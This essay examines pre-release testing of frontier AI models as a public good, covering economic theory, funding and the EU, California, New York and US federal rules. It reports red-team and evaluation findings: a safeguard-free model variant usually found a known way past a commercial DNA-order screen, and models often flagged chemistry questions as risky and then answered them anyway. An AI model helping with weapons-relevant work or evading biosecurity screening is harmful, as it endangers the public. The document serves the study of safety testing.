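# Experimentation as a public good in AI regulation: who funds and shares the testing that regulators rely on

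## Pre-release testing and the regulators that depend on it

Pre-release testing means running experiments on an AI model before its general release to find out what it can do and what harm might result. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and decide when to release them. Several governments now have rules that rely on the results of these tests, though officials run only some of the tests themselves.

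Whoever pays for a test captures only part of the value of its results. If a tester learns that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, rival developers and other governments would also benefit from knowing it, and sharing the finding costs almost nothing.

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using, such as the light from a street lamp. Many people can also share a club good without using it up, but its owner can exclude non-members, as a streaming service does with its films. A spillover is a benefit or harm to someone other than the party whose choice caused it, such as the smoke from a neighbour's bonfire. Free riding means benefiting from what others pay for without contributing, as when a household drives on a private lane but never helps pay for repairs.

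### One test, from access to release

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tests how useful AI models would be to people who might misuse biology. In 2026, OpenAI gave it several successive versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest flagship model at the time. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the work.

OpenAI first gave testers more access than a customer gets. It switched off the filters that normally block hazardous queries and supplied a "railfree" variant, a version without the refusals that developers train into a finished model. This variant is important because a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or has just been trained to refuse.

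SecureBio then gave the model four sets of hard biology questions and compared its scores with those of PhD-level experts. It also set multi-step tasks, such as rebuilding a published biological software tool from the paper that describes it, and its own virologists and molecular biologists questioned the railfree variant by hand. On three of the four question sets, the model beat every model that SecureBio had tested before. On one of them, a test of knowledge that only a few specialists hold, it scored 68%, about nine percentage points above its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Another task involved getting past the screening that commercial DNA makers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The railfree variant usually found a known way past one commercial screen, though a criminal would find the method inconvenient. The version that OpenAI meant to launch refused the task.

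SecureBio wrote up and published the results. OpenAI had suggested ways of getting the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. OpenAI made the release decision and first released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio did not measure how well the biological safeguards worked until after that release. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, where the best models refuse more than 90%, and answered 99% of harmless ones.

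Outside reviewers often have little time to test a model. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Others have had anything from no access before release to more than twenty working days.

A worrying test result tends to change the terms of a release rather than stop it. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Anthropic judged that its Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released the model with the same safeguards as the previous version.

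Anthropic made the same kind of judgement about another model, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for it. The reviewers agreed that the model probably fell short of the higher danger level. They also noted that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of that part of the assessment.

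Officials, rather than the developer, sometimes decide whether a model stays available. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

### What each kind of test can show

SecureBio mostly ran evaluations, which are structured tests that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluations are useful because testers can repeat them on the next model and compare the results. However, a model's score does not directly measure how much the model helps a person.

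*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a chemistry test that was not part of pre-release testing. The company Scale AI built its 600 questions with input from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Each question could serve either legitimate research or an attempt to poison someone. Models alone answered about half correctly on average, and the best answered about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored around 32% without a model and around 48% with one. The models often identified a question as risky and then answered it anyway.

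"Uplift" is the gain a person gets from using a model, so measuring it requires people as well as models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on computer-based biology problems that they worked on for up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

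Laboratory work gave a very different result. Between June and August 2025, Active Site, another Cambridge non-profit, had 153 novices attempt the steps involved in producing a virus in a laboratory. It reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that four of those with AI help (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with the internet alone (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction, but it counts against the idea that a high score on a quiz translates directly into laboratory skill.

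The trial's headline result also became outdated quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 do better. A regulator who relied on the headline result in late 2026 would be using evidence about models that developers have since replaced.

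Red teaming is a less tidy form of testing, in which a developer or tester has experts attack or misuse a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, did this for a company he declines to name. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* reports that the chatbot offered him ideas for an attack that he had not thought to ask about. The company made a few changes, which Relman considered insufficient. Anthropic's head of safety policy responded that plausible-sounding text is far from what an attacker would need to act.

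A case like this shows that a failure exists but not how often it occurs, and a red team that finds nothing may have missed something. Outsiders also cannot check Relman's account, because he withholds the pathogen's name, with good reason.

In beta testing, a developer releases a model to a limited group of users to learn about its effects. The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol could serve that purpose, even if OpenAI also had other aims. Beta testing is the only method that shows how people use a model when nobody has set them a task. But it can cause real harm, and the behaviour of trusted organisations is a poor guide to what a malicious user would do.

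### Why officials use evidence they did not produce

Before release, nobody else can run a model without the developer's permission. If the model stays on the company's own servers, only the developer can switch off the filters or supply a version that doesn't refuse requests. Wider access also creates a risk for the company, because each outsider with deep access adds another way for someone to steal the model or learn how it works.

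Computing power is a second obstacle, because a model's score often depends on how much of it the tester allows. The reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 objected to a biology design task that limited the model to a million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). They put the price of that allowance at $50 for a comparable model and estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times the resources, so the model might have done better with a larger allowance. Because the reviewers were working from public evidence, they could only recommend that Anthropic raise the allowance or justify it.

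Developers and a few specialist testers have most of the expertise. Even the chemistry test that CAISSI helped to plan came from a company.

Governments do some of this testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that leading developers agreed in 2026 to submit models to the US government for tests of cyber, biological and chemical risk before release. Both governments fund their institutes from public budgets. But the American tests rely on agreements rather than on a legal power to demand the model. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

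Officials therefore lack evidence on whatever developers leave untested. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) looked for controlled trials with human participants at seven developers and found one, at Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some using only the internet and others using a version of Claude without safeguards. With no trials listed for the other six developers, a regulator could not compare the seven on this point.

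### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the plainest duty to test, requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and document the work. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out the details, and developers may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model and bring in independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies, for instance when they cannot find a qualified one. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts the EU's direct disclosure to regulators with California's reliance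 on publication. Neither the Act nor the Code creates a fee or a fund for testing, so developers pay for their own evaluations.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, lets developers choose their own tests. Its core section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses dangerous capabilities and how it approaches the use of third parties. When it releases a new model, the company must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives a separate summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from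 the company's internal use of its models.

The section does not require developers to hire outside testers, nor does it specify who would pay for them. An earlier draft required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted section does not. The section does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but someone has to notice them, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

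New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. Much of the act closely follows California's law. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer again assesses its own models and publishes summaries. It sends the summaries on internal use confidentially to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which may share them with other government bodies and consider additional reporting requirements. A large developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and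 up to $3 million for each later one.

Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large developers must pay pro rata shares of the cost of administering the Act. These payments fund the office but not tests, and the Act does not require the office to run any.

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the government does the testing and the developer may decline. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, covers only cyber capabilities. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring those capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other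 "trusted partners", which may be well before its public release. The results go to the agencies, which share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order expressly rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one agency both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, partly because they do not depend on developers' money. The order makes everything in it subject to "the availability of appropriations", and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the funding for several of the order's new tasks is unclear. The only cost the order assigns to a named department is that of its own publication, which the Department of War must pay.

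## Which parts of test evidence are public goods

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol produced a result for that model, a test (the questions, tasks and software) that SecureBio can run again on other models, and a method that included comparing the model's scores with those of PhD-level experts. The work also added to general knowledge about what AI can do in biology.

Whether each of these is a public good depends on non-rivalry (one party's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludability (nobody can keep others out). In 1954 Paul Samuelson defined a "collective consumption good" by non-rivalry alone. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Richard Musgrave first combined the two properties in 1969. Test evidence is often non-rival but excludable.

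| Output | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Result for one model | No | Yes, until someone publishes or leaks it |
| The test itself | Not if others only run it, but yes if a developer trains on it | Yes, if the owner keeps the questions secret |
| Method | No | Only partly |
| General knowledge about a risk | No | Hardly at all once it is out |

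A test result for one model is partly private because much of its value goes to one company. OpenAI can use the findings on GPT-5.6 Sol to set its filters and launch terms, while Anthropic can't apply GPT-5.6 Sol's score to Claude. But Anthropic can still learn from the result. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. The finding benefits everyone who uses the metal, as well as an inventor who then decides to examine chemically related metals. Similarly, a developer that reads about a rival's model getting past a DNA-screening system has a good reason to try the same task on its own model.

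Methods spread more easily. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the first researcher often bears a fixed cost that later ones avoid, since copying or building on a known invention is easier than creating it. Anyone can now copy the design of Active Site's laboratory trial, though they would still have to recruit and supervise their own novices. In *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, Stiglitz compares such expenses to the cost of fetching water from a public lake. People may have to pay to get and use knowledge, but the knowledge itself can remain free.

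General knowledge about a risk comes closest to the textbook case of a public good. The finding that a high quiz score does not translate directly into laboratory skill is useful to every developer and health ministry, and nobody can withdraw it once it is published. It can go out of date, as Active Site's headline result did, but the number of people who read it does not affect that.

Few real goods are purely public or purely private. Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician* that the economist Stephen Enke made this complaint about Samuelson's theory in 1955, citing highways, hospitals and libraries among his examples. Samuelson agreed that many government activities were a blend of public and private.

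### When a test is worth funding

Samuelson's theory includes a condition for how much of a public good to provide. With bread, each person eats different loaves, so the total demand at a given price is the number of loaves that everyone wants. With a public good, everyone shares the same thing, so the sum to work out is how much they would all pay for it. Society should keep adding to the good until everyone's benefit from the last unit, added together, equals the cost of that unit:

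MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is one party's marginal benefit, the value to that party of a little more of the good, and MC is the marginal cost of providing it. A single test, which someone either runs or doesn't, is worth funding if its total benefit to all parties exceeds its cost.

Suppose a test costs $4 million and is worth $1 million to each of five developers and $10 million to the public. The total benefit is $15 million, so the test is worth funding, with a net gain of $11 million. But no developer will fund it alone, because that developer would spend $4 million to gain $1 million.

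The five developers would gain $5 million together, so each could pay $800,000 and still benefit. Each would gain more if the other four paid, so each has a reason to wait. If the test were worth only $700,000 to each developer, their combined gain would be $3.5 million, less than the test's $4 million cost. They would have no reason to fund it even if all five could be trusted to pay, though its total value would still be $13.5 million.

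The same arithmetic shows when a trial is large enough. Suppose doubling the number of human participants would make the results more precise but cost another $4 million. If the extra precision is worth $200,000 to each of the five developers and $2 million to the public, the added benefit is only $3 million, so the larger trial isn't worth it.

In practice nobody knows these numbers. Samuelson recognised that people may hide what a public good is worth to them, hoping others will pay, and Hammond observes that Samuelson never found a workable solution. A developer that expects to be charged in proportion to its benefit will say the test is worth very little. The public's $10 million benefit is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how much the test reduces the chance of a rare disaster. The condition is still useful for checking an argument about who should pay.

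### Tests that publication uses up

A set of test questions is non-rival in the sense that two governments can use it at the same time without interfering with each other. But if a developer trains a model on the questions and answers, the model may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet.

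Published test questions are rather like a fishery, which Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, use as an example of a "common pool" resource, one that is open to everyone but can be depleted. Researchers can read the questions without depleting them, but once a developer has trained a model on them, a regulator can no longer trust that model's score.

Scale AI and CAISSI tried to avoid this with DualChem, the chemistry benchmark they built together. When Scale released its findings in October 2026, it kept the questions secret, which makes DualChem a held-out test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell, Scale's global head of policy, as saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions instead of the skill behind them. Fenkell has a commercial reason to want governments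 to have their own tests, because Scale builds them, but the evidence for overfitting doesn't depend on his word.

Scale did share the accuracy of the roughly 30 frontier models it tested, along with a finding about their judgement. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often in the opposite case, but they did neither. Any developer can now check its own model for the same fault without seeing the DualChem questions.

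Secrecy also prevents outside chemists from checking whether the questions are fair or the marking is right, so they have to trust Scale, CAISSI and the PhD-level reviewers who went over the questions. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. If a model stays on its developer's servers, testers have to send the questions there and rely on the developer not to keep them for training.

A held-out test is best described as a club good, and the group with access probably has to stay small to protect its questions. The budget depends a good deal on how long those questions stay secret. A $4 million test costs $400,000 per model if it serves ten models before its questions leak, but $2 million per model if it serves only two. A replacement may also take time to build. Scale and CAISSI announced their partnership in February 2025, and DualChem is its first benchmark.

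### Findings that help attackers

Stiglitz argues that excluding anyone from knowledge is wasteful, even where exclusion is possible, because one more user costs nothing. This argument is convincing for a mathematical theorem, but it fails for a working method of getting dangerous DNA past a commercial screen, because the next user may be planning an attack.

Such a finding adds a negative number to Samuelson's sum. Suppose the full report on the $4 million test, with its $15 million of benefits, would also help attackers enough to cause $12 million of expected harm. The total falls to $3 million, and the test is no longer worth its cost. If the tester leaves out the method, defenders lose $2 million of benefit because they have less to work with, but the expected harm drops to $1 million. The total is then $12 million, and the test is well worth running. So a regulator deciding whether to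 fund a test like this must also decide how much of the report to release.

Test results can help malicious users even when they leave out step-by-step instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has a low refusal rate on high-risk prompts. A regulator needs that figure to judge OpenAI's safeguards, and customers might reasonably want it too, but it also gives a malicious user a hint about which model to try.

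### The economic case for public money

The argument that private firms will underfund this work goes back at least to Arrow, who treated research as the production of information. He expected firms to underinvest because research is risky, the owner of the information can capture only part of its value, and any number of people can use the same information once it exists. Legal protection helps only somewhat, since using information productively reveals some of it and employees take knowledge with them when they change firms.

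Arrow also noticed that information is hard to sell, because a buyer can't tell what it is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. A developer that tried to sell a rival its report on a new danger would face this problem. If the developer kept the report to itself, others couldn't use it.

Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose output is used mainly in other research. In AI testing, the nearest equivalent is general knowledge about a risk. Arrow concluded that the government, or another agency not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance research if society was to get the right amount. The inventors in his model hoped to find something they could use, whereas a developer that tests for danger may find a reason to delay its own product, so its incentive to look is probably weaker.

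Stiglitz, then the World Bank's chief economist, argued that most knowledge is a global public good because, like a theorem, it is as true in Russia as in the United States. If CAISSI establishes that models can help novices make a toxin, the Japanese government can use the finding without having paid for it. Some knowledge, such as knowledge about a country's institutions, is useful mainly in that country. Test results on whether a model follows one country's election law would be another example.

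He also warned that officials who award grants may choose badly with public money. Patents and copyright let people profit from their own ideas, so they risk their own money and have reason to choose carefully. The concern is reasonable for AI testing, since developers know more than officials about where their models might fail. But patents are a poor remedy here, because charging people to learn about a danger would keep the warning from some who need it.

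The closest precedent comes from medicine. Lewis, Reichman and So (2007) argued that clinical trial results are a public good and that the government should oversee and at least partly fund the trials. Drug companies had suppressed unfavourable findings, and many medical groups wanted a law requiring them to disclose all their results. Lewis and colleagues thought disclosure would not be enough, because a company that pays for its own trials can avoid the ones that might go badly. Nobody may ever compare two equivalent drugs head to head, for example, or follow up a suspected side effect. They also said the system made results "artificially scarce", because companies could easily withhold them.

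Lewis and colleagues proposed that the government award testing contracts by competition to organisations with no ties to drug companies. The money could come from general taxation or a tax on the industry. Companies would still pay a significant share of the cost, so that they wouldn't send every marginal drug for testing at public expense. Lewis and colleagues expected the total cost of testing to fall, partly because investigators would duplicate less work and could compare results more easily.

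The record of privately held trials supports their complaint. The anti-corruption research centre U4 describes 74 trials of one group of drugs. Researchers published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results. Of the 36 with negative results, they left 22 unpublished, published 11 as if they were positive, and published only three as negative.

However, U4 also notes that, according to numerous studies, trials funded or run by public health bodies, universities and charities are even less likely to report their results. To make the evidence public, a government that funds AI tests would also have to require the testers to report what they found.

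The proposal has not had much success either. In CEPR (2008), the economist Dean Baker built on it and called for separating drug development from drug testing financially. *Remove the For-Profit Variable from Clinical Drug Trials* was still arguing for full public funding after more than a decade of such calls.

Differences between drugs and AI models also affect how far the case carries over. A drug's chemistry stays the same, so a trial can remain useful for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months. That weakens the case for funding one model's result and strengthens the case for funding methods and reusable tests. Lewis and colleagues could also say that disclosure would leave drug patents intact, but AI developers rely more on secrecy, and a detailed test report might reveal something about how they built the model.

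### Evidence that contracts keep secret

Much of this evidence is arguably not a public good. If a tester signs a confidentiality agreement, the result is a private good of the developer, or a club good if the developer shares it with a few others. It becomes public only when a law or contract requires disclosure, so whether it is public is a policy choice.

Long and Woolley argue that writers on global public goods find them everywhere because they describe things so abstractly. One person's health doesn't take away from anyone else's, but a surgeon can't operate on two patients at once, and a hospital can turn people away. Knowledge in the abstract benefits everyone, but patents and universities exclude people. By the same reasoning, "AI safety knowledge" sounds like a public good, but a particular report on a company's server isn't one, because the company can keep others from reading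 it.

They are right about excludability, and exclusion can help pay for tests. In the example above, the five developers could form a club and share the $4 million cost. Each would spend $800,000 and gain $1 million. Other developers couldn't free ride, because the club would keep the report from anyone who hadn't paid.

If the club keeps the report entirely to itself, the public loses the $10 million that the test is worth to it, and society gets $5 million of value instead of $15 million. A contract can stop other people from using the report, but it doesn't raise the cost of letting them use it. Long and Woolley themselves quote the economist Lawrence Summers's point that people produce too little knowledge if they can't exclude others from it, but if they can, they exclude others and waste much of its value.

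A developer can also recover that value without publishing, by sending its report in confidence to a regulator, as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice do. If the regulator then makes the developer fix a dangerous fault, everyone is safer, including people who have never heard of the report. This safety is a public good even though the report remains a club good, and the developer still can't charge the public for the safety.

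How far policy determines access to test evidence depends on the kind of evidence. Access to a result on one model is mostly a policy choice, since a law can require the developer to publish a summary, as California's does. General knowledge is harder to keep secret. Stiglitz notes that a firm may keep its process for making a new alloy secret, but competitors can analyse the alloy's composition once it is sold. Similarly, a developer that suddenly tightens its safeguards against biological misuse reveals to its rivals that it has found something worrying, even if its contracts require secrecy.

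Long and Woolley warn that even when markets supply too little of something, governments may not do better, because officials can be short-sighted and badly informed too. Governments also free-ride on one another. A government that expects the American or British institute to run an expensive test has much the same reason not to fund it as a developer that expects its rivals to pay.

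## Why competing developers may produce too little evidence

In the earlier example, no developer would pay for the $4 million test alone, because each would gain only $1 million from it. But developers can also fail to run a test that would be worth its full cost to any one of them.

### Waiting for someone else to test

Suppose a test costs $3 million, and every developer gains $5 million if anyone runs it. A developer that runs the test nets $2 million, but it nets the full $5 million if a rival runs it instead. Each developer would therefore rather leave the test to another, and if they all do, nobody runs it and none of them gains anything.

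Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analyses this kind of game, in which one volunteer can provide something for a whole group. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. Any commuter could report it, but each may assume that someone else will.

There would be no problem if everyone knew which developer would run the test. That developer would still gain $2 million, and the others would have no reason to pay for a second test. But nothing in the game determines which developer it should be. When the developers are all alike and can't coordinate, the natural outcome to consider is the symmetric equilibrium, in which every developer tests with the same probability and none could do better by changing only its own choice.

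Let n be the number of developers and q the probability that any one of them does not test. A developer that tests gets 5 − 3 = 2 for certain. A developer that doesn't test gets 5, unless the other n − 1 developers all hold back too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. Developers will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good:

2 = 5(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so qⁿ⁻¹ = 3/5

The probability that nobody tests is qⁿ, which equals (3/5)^(n/(n−1)).

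With two developers, each has a 40% chance of testing, and there is a 36% chance that neither does. With five, each has only about a 12% chance of testing, and the chance that nobody tests rises to about 53%. That chance approaches 60% as the group grows. The test would cost $3 million and be worth $25 million to the five developers together, yet more than half the time nobody runs it. Developers can also waste money by duplicating a test. With two developers, there is a 16% chance that both pay for the same one.

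These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The developers choose at the same time, have the same costs and benefits, care only about their own gains and can't sign a binding agreement. One test is enough for everyone, and everyone sees the result. If one developer stood to gain far more than the rest, the others could reasonably expect it to run the test. The game therefore fits reusable tests, methods and general knowledge about a risk better than a result for one AI model, which is worth most to the company that made the model. If developers keep their results secret, each may instead pay to discover the same thing.

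People's behavior in laboratories only partly matches the theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, when the theory predicts they would be less likely. They could explain this by assuming that people's decisions are partly random.

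Bergstrom and colleagues found another reason for optimism when they gave $10 to everyone in a group except one person and let the others volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help. Between 15% and 36% of people wanted to be the one who helped, even if somebody else would have done it, depending on the amount and on whether the organisers named the donors. A large group almost always includes someone like this, which helps to explain how Wikipedia gets written.

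The frontier AI industry has few developers, though. If each of five developers independently had a 15% chance of being so eager, the chance that none was would be 44%. With twenty developers, it would be only 4%. Companies also answer to investors, so the behaviour of people giving away a few dollars is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

### Learning from other people's experiments

The volunteer's dilemma treats testing as a single decision. In practice developers test repeatedly, see some of what their rivals find, and decide whether to carry on. Economists study this with "two-armed bandits", imagined slot machines with two arms. One arm pays a known amount, while the other might pay more or less, and a player can find out only by trying it.

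*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended this problem to many players who face the same choice and learn from one another's attempts. The information from each attempt becomes a public good, so each player is tempted to choose the safe option and watch the others take the risk.

In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) use a simpler model to show how strong this temptation can be. In their example, health authorities each decide how many patients should get a new drug. Only a good drug produces successes, and they come at random times. Every day without a success makes all the authorities more pessimistic, and the first success anywhere proves to all of them that the drug is good.

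Keller and colleagues work out how pessimistic a group should become before it gives up. If N players cooperate, they should stop when the probability that the risky option is good falls to

p = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

Here s is the safe option's payoff, and g is the average payoff of a good risky option. μ is the players' impatience relative to how quickly a good option produces successes. If s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, a lone player stops when the probability falls to 1/3, while five cooperating players continue until it falls to 1/7.

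Five selfish players stop testing the drug once they think the chance that it is good has fallen to 1/3, the same point at which one player alone would stop. This holds in the symmetric equilibrium for any number of players, and in every equilibrium where each player uses one arm at a time and switches only a finite number of times. If the drug is good and the group starts out giving it an even chance of being good, selfish players will wrongly abandon it half the time, compared with one time in six for cooperating players.

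The selfish players stop early because each pays the full cost of its own experiments but gets only a fifth of the group's benefit. A cooperating group adds up everyone's benefit, as in Samuelson's condition, so it keeps experimenting after selfish players would stop. Selfish players also learn too slowly because they spend part of their time on the safe option while waiting for news from the others. They can do better by sharing the burden more evenly. If they take turns at smaller and smaller experiments, they can get close to the right total amount of experimentation, though still not at the right speed.

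Bolton and Harris also identified the encouragement effect, which works against free riding. A player may experiment today so that a promising result leads others to experiment tomorrow, because that player will then learn from their work too. This requires that today's result changes what the others do, and that the first player can learn something from their later experiments. The drug example doesn't meet the second condition, because a single success settles the question and leaves the player who had it with nothing more to learn.

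The encouragement effect returns when players are learning how often something fails. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, use the example of aircraft makers that replaced older batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After investigators suspected the new batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to the older type for its A350. Each day without a fire would have made every manufacturer slightly more confident, without proving that the batteries were safe. Companies learning this way keep experimenting at levels of doubt where a lone company would stop. Free riding still outweighs encouragement overall, but companies experiment as much as they should if they start out optimistic enough about the technology.

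*Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its analysis, players choose between exploring, which creates knowledge for everyone, and profiting from what they already know. Shared knowledge speeds up later discoveries, and the prospect of those discoveries leads players to explore more, which can substantially reduce free-riding.

Similarly, an AI developer that publishes a good way to measure a danger may prompt its rivals to measure their own models and publish the scores. The developer would then learn things it couldn't have learned alone, but only if its rivals publish.

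In most of this theory's experiments, players learn about a technology by using it, as when people learn about a battery from passenger flights rather than laboratory tests. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is releasing a model, and the public bears some of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Releasing too early, or letting a rival go first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, analyse how competition affects the choice between testing an AI model and releasing it. In their two-period game, two developers each have one AI model, and neither knows whether its model is safe.

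In the first period, each developer either releases its model or waits. Releasing a model reveals to everyone whether it is safe. If a released model is unsafe, it causes harm, and its developer pays some of the damages and withdraws it before the second period. A developer that waits tests its model, and its rival doesn't see the result. The test never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe model only some of the time. In the second period, a developer that waited decides whether to release its model.

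A first-mover advantage and correlated risks create the tension. A developer that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later. Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons for this advantage, such as the data early users provide and the trouble of switching to another product. The two models' risks are correlated because developers build them in similar ways, so if one model turns out to be unsafe, the other probably is too.

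Some illustrative numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose a safe model earns $100 million per period for a developer that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it $100 million in damages. Two developers that release at the same time split these amounts equally. The models are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and both periods count equally. Putting two sets of values for the remaining quantities into the formulas gives these expected profits, in millions of dollars:

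| | Race to the bottom | Insufficient entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the models are unsafe | 55% | 60% |
| Share of unsafe models that the test catches | 95% | 75% |
| Market share that a sole first mover keeps | 80% | 55% |
| Profit if both release at once | 17.5 each | 10 each |
| Profit if both wait and test | 19.8 each | 6.9 each |
| Profit if only one releases at once | 26 for that one, 9 for the other | 2 for that one, 18 for the other |

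With the first set of numbers, releasing at once is better whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, a developer earns 26 by releasing and 19.8 by waiting. If the rival releases, it earns 17.5 by releasing and 9 by waiting. So both release without testing and earn 17.5 each, when they could have earned 19.8 each if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

With the second set, waiting is better whatever the rival does. If the rival releases, a developer that waits can learn from that release whether its own model is safe, and it loses little of the market by arriving late. It earns 18 by waiting, compared with 10 by also releasing. If the rival waits, the developer earns 6.9 by also waiting and only 2 by releasing alone. Both therefore wait, though each would earn 10 if both released. The result is insufficient entry, caused here by free riding on the rival's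 release.

The conditions for a race are easiest to see when the test is perfect, so that developers learn nothing extra from an early release. The cost of releasing early is the expected loss in the first period, which is $10 million when there is a 55% chance that the models are unsafe. The gain from releasing first is the chance that both models are safe, multiplied by the extra market share and by the profit at stake. If a first mover keeps 80% of the market instead of 50%, the gain is 45% × 30% × $100 million, or $13.5 million. This is more than the expected loss, so both developers release early.

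If the first mover keeps only 70%, the gain falls to $9 million, which is too little for a developer to accept a $10 million loss alone. If its rival also releases, they split the loss and each bears $5 million, so releasing is worthwhile. Both could therefore wait, or both could release because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues describe the second outcome as a race driven by "fear of missing out". At 60%, the gain is $4.5 million, which is less than even the shared loss, so both wait.

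Developers are more likely to race when their AI models are similar. If one model is safe, the other probably is too, so a developer can expect a serious competitor later and has more to gain from being first. But similarity also makes a rival's release more informative, which gives a developer more reason to wait for it. Developers free ride on a rival's release instead of racing when the models are very similar, the test is fairly weak and the first mover's advantage is small.

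The effect of competition also depends on how risky the models are. When damages equal one period's profit and both periods count equally, competition causes no distortion if the chance of an unsafe model is below 50%, because releasing at once also maximises the developers' joint profit. Just above 50%, competition causes a race to the bottom, and at higher risk it causes insufficient entry. Above about 73%, both developers wait, as they would if they cooperated. These results assume that when two outcomes are possible, the developers settle on the more profitable one. Fear of missing out would make races more common.

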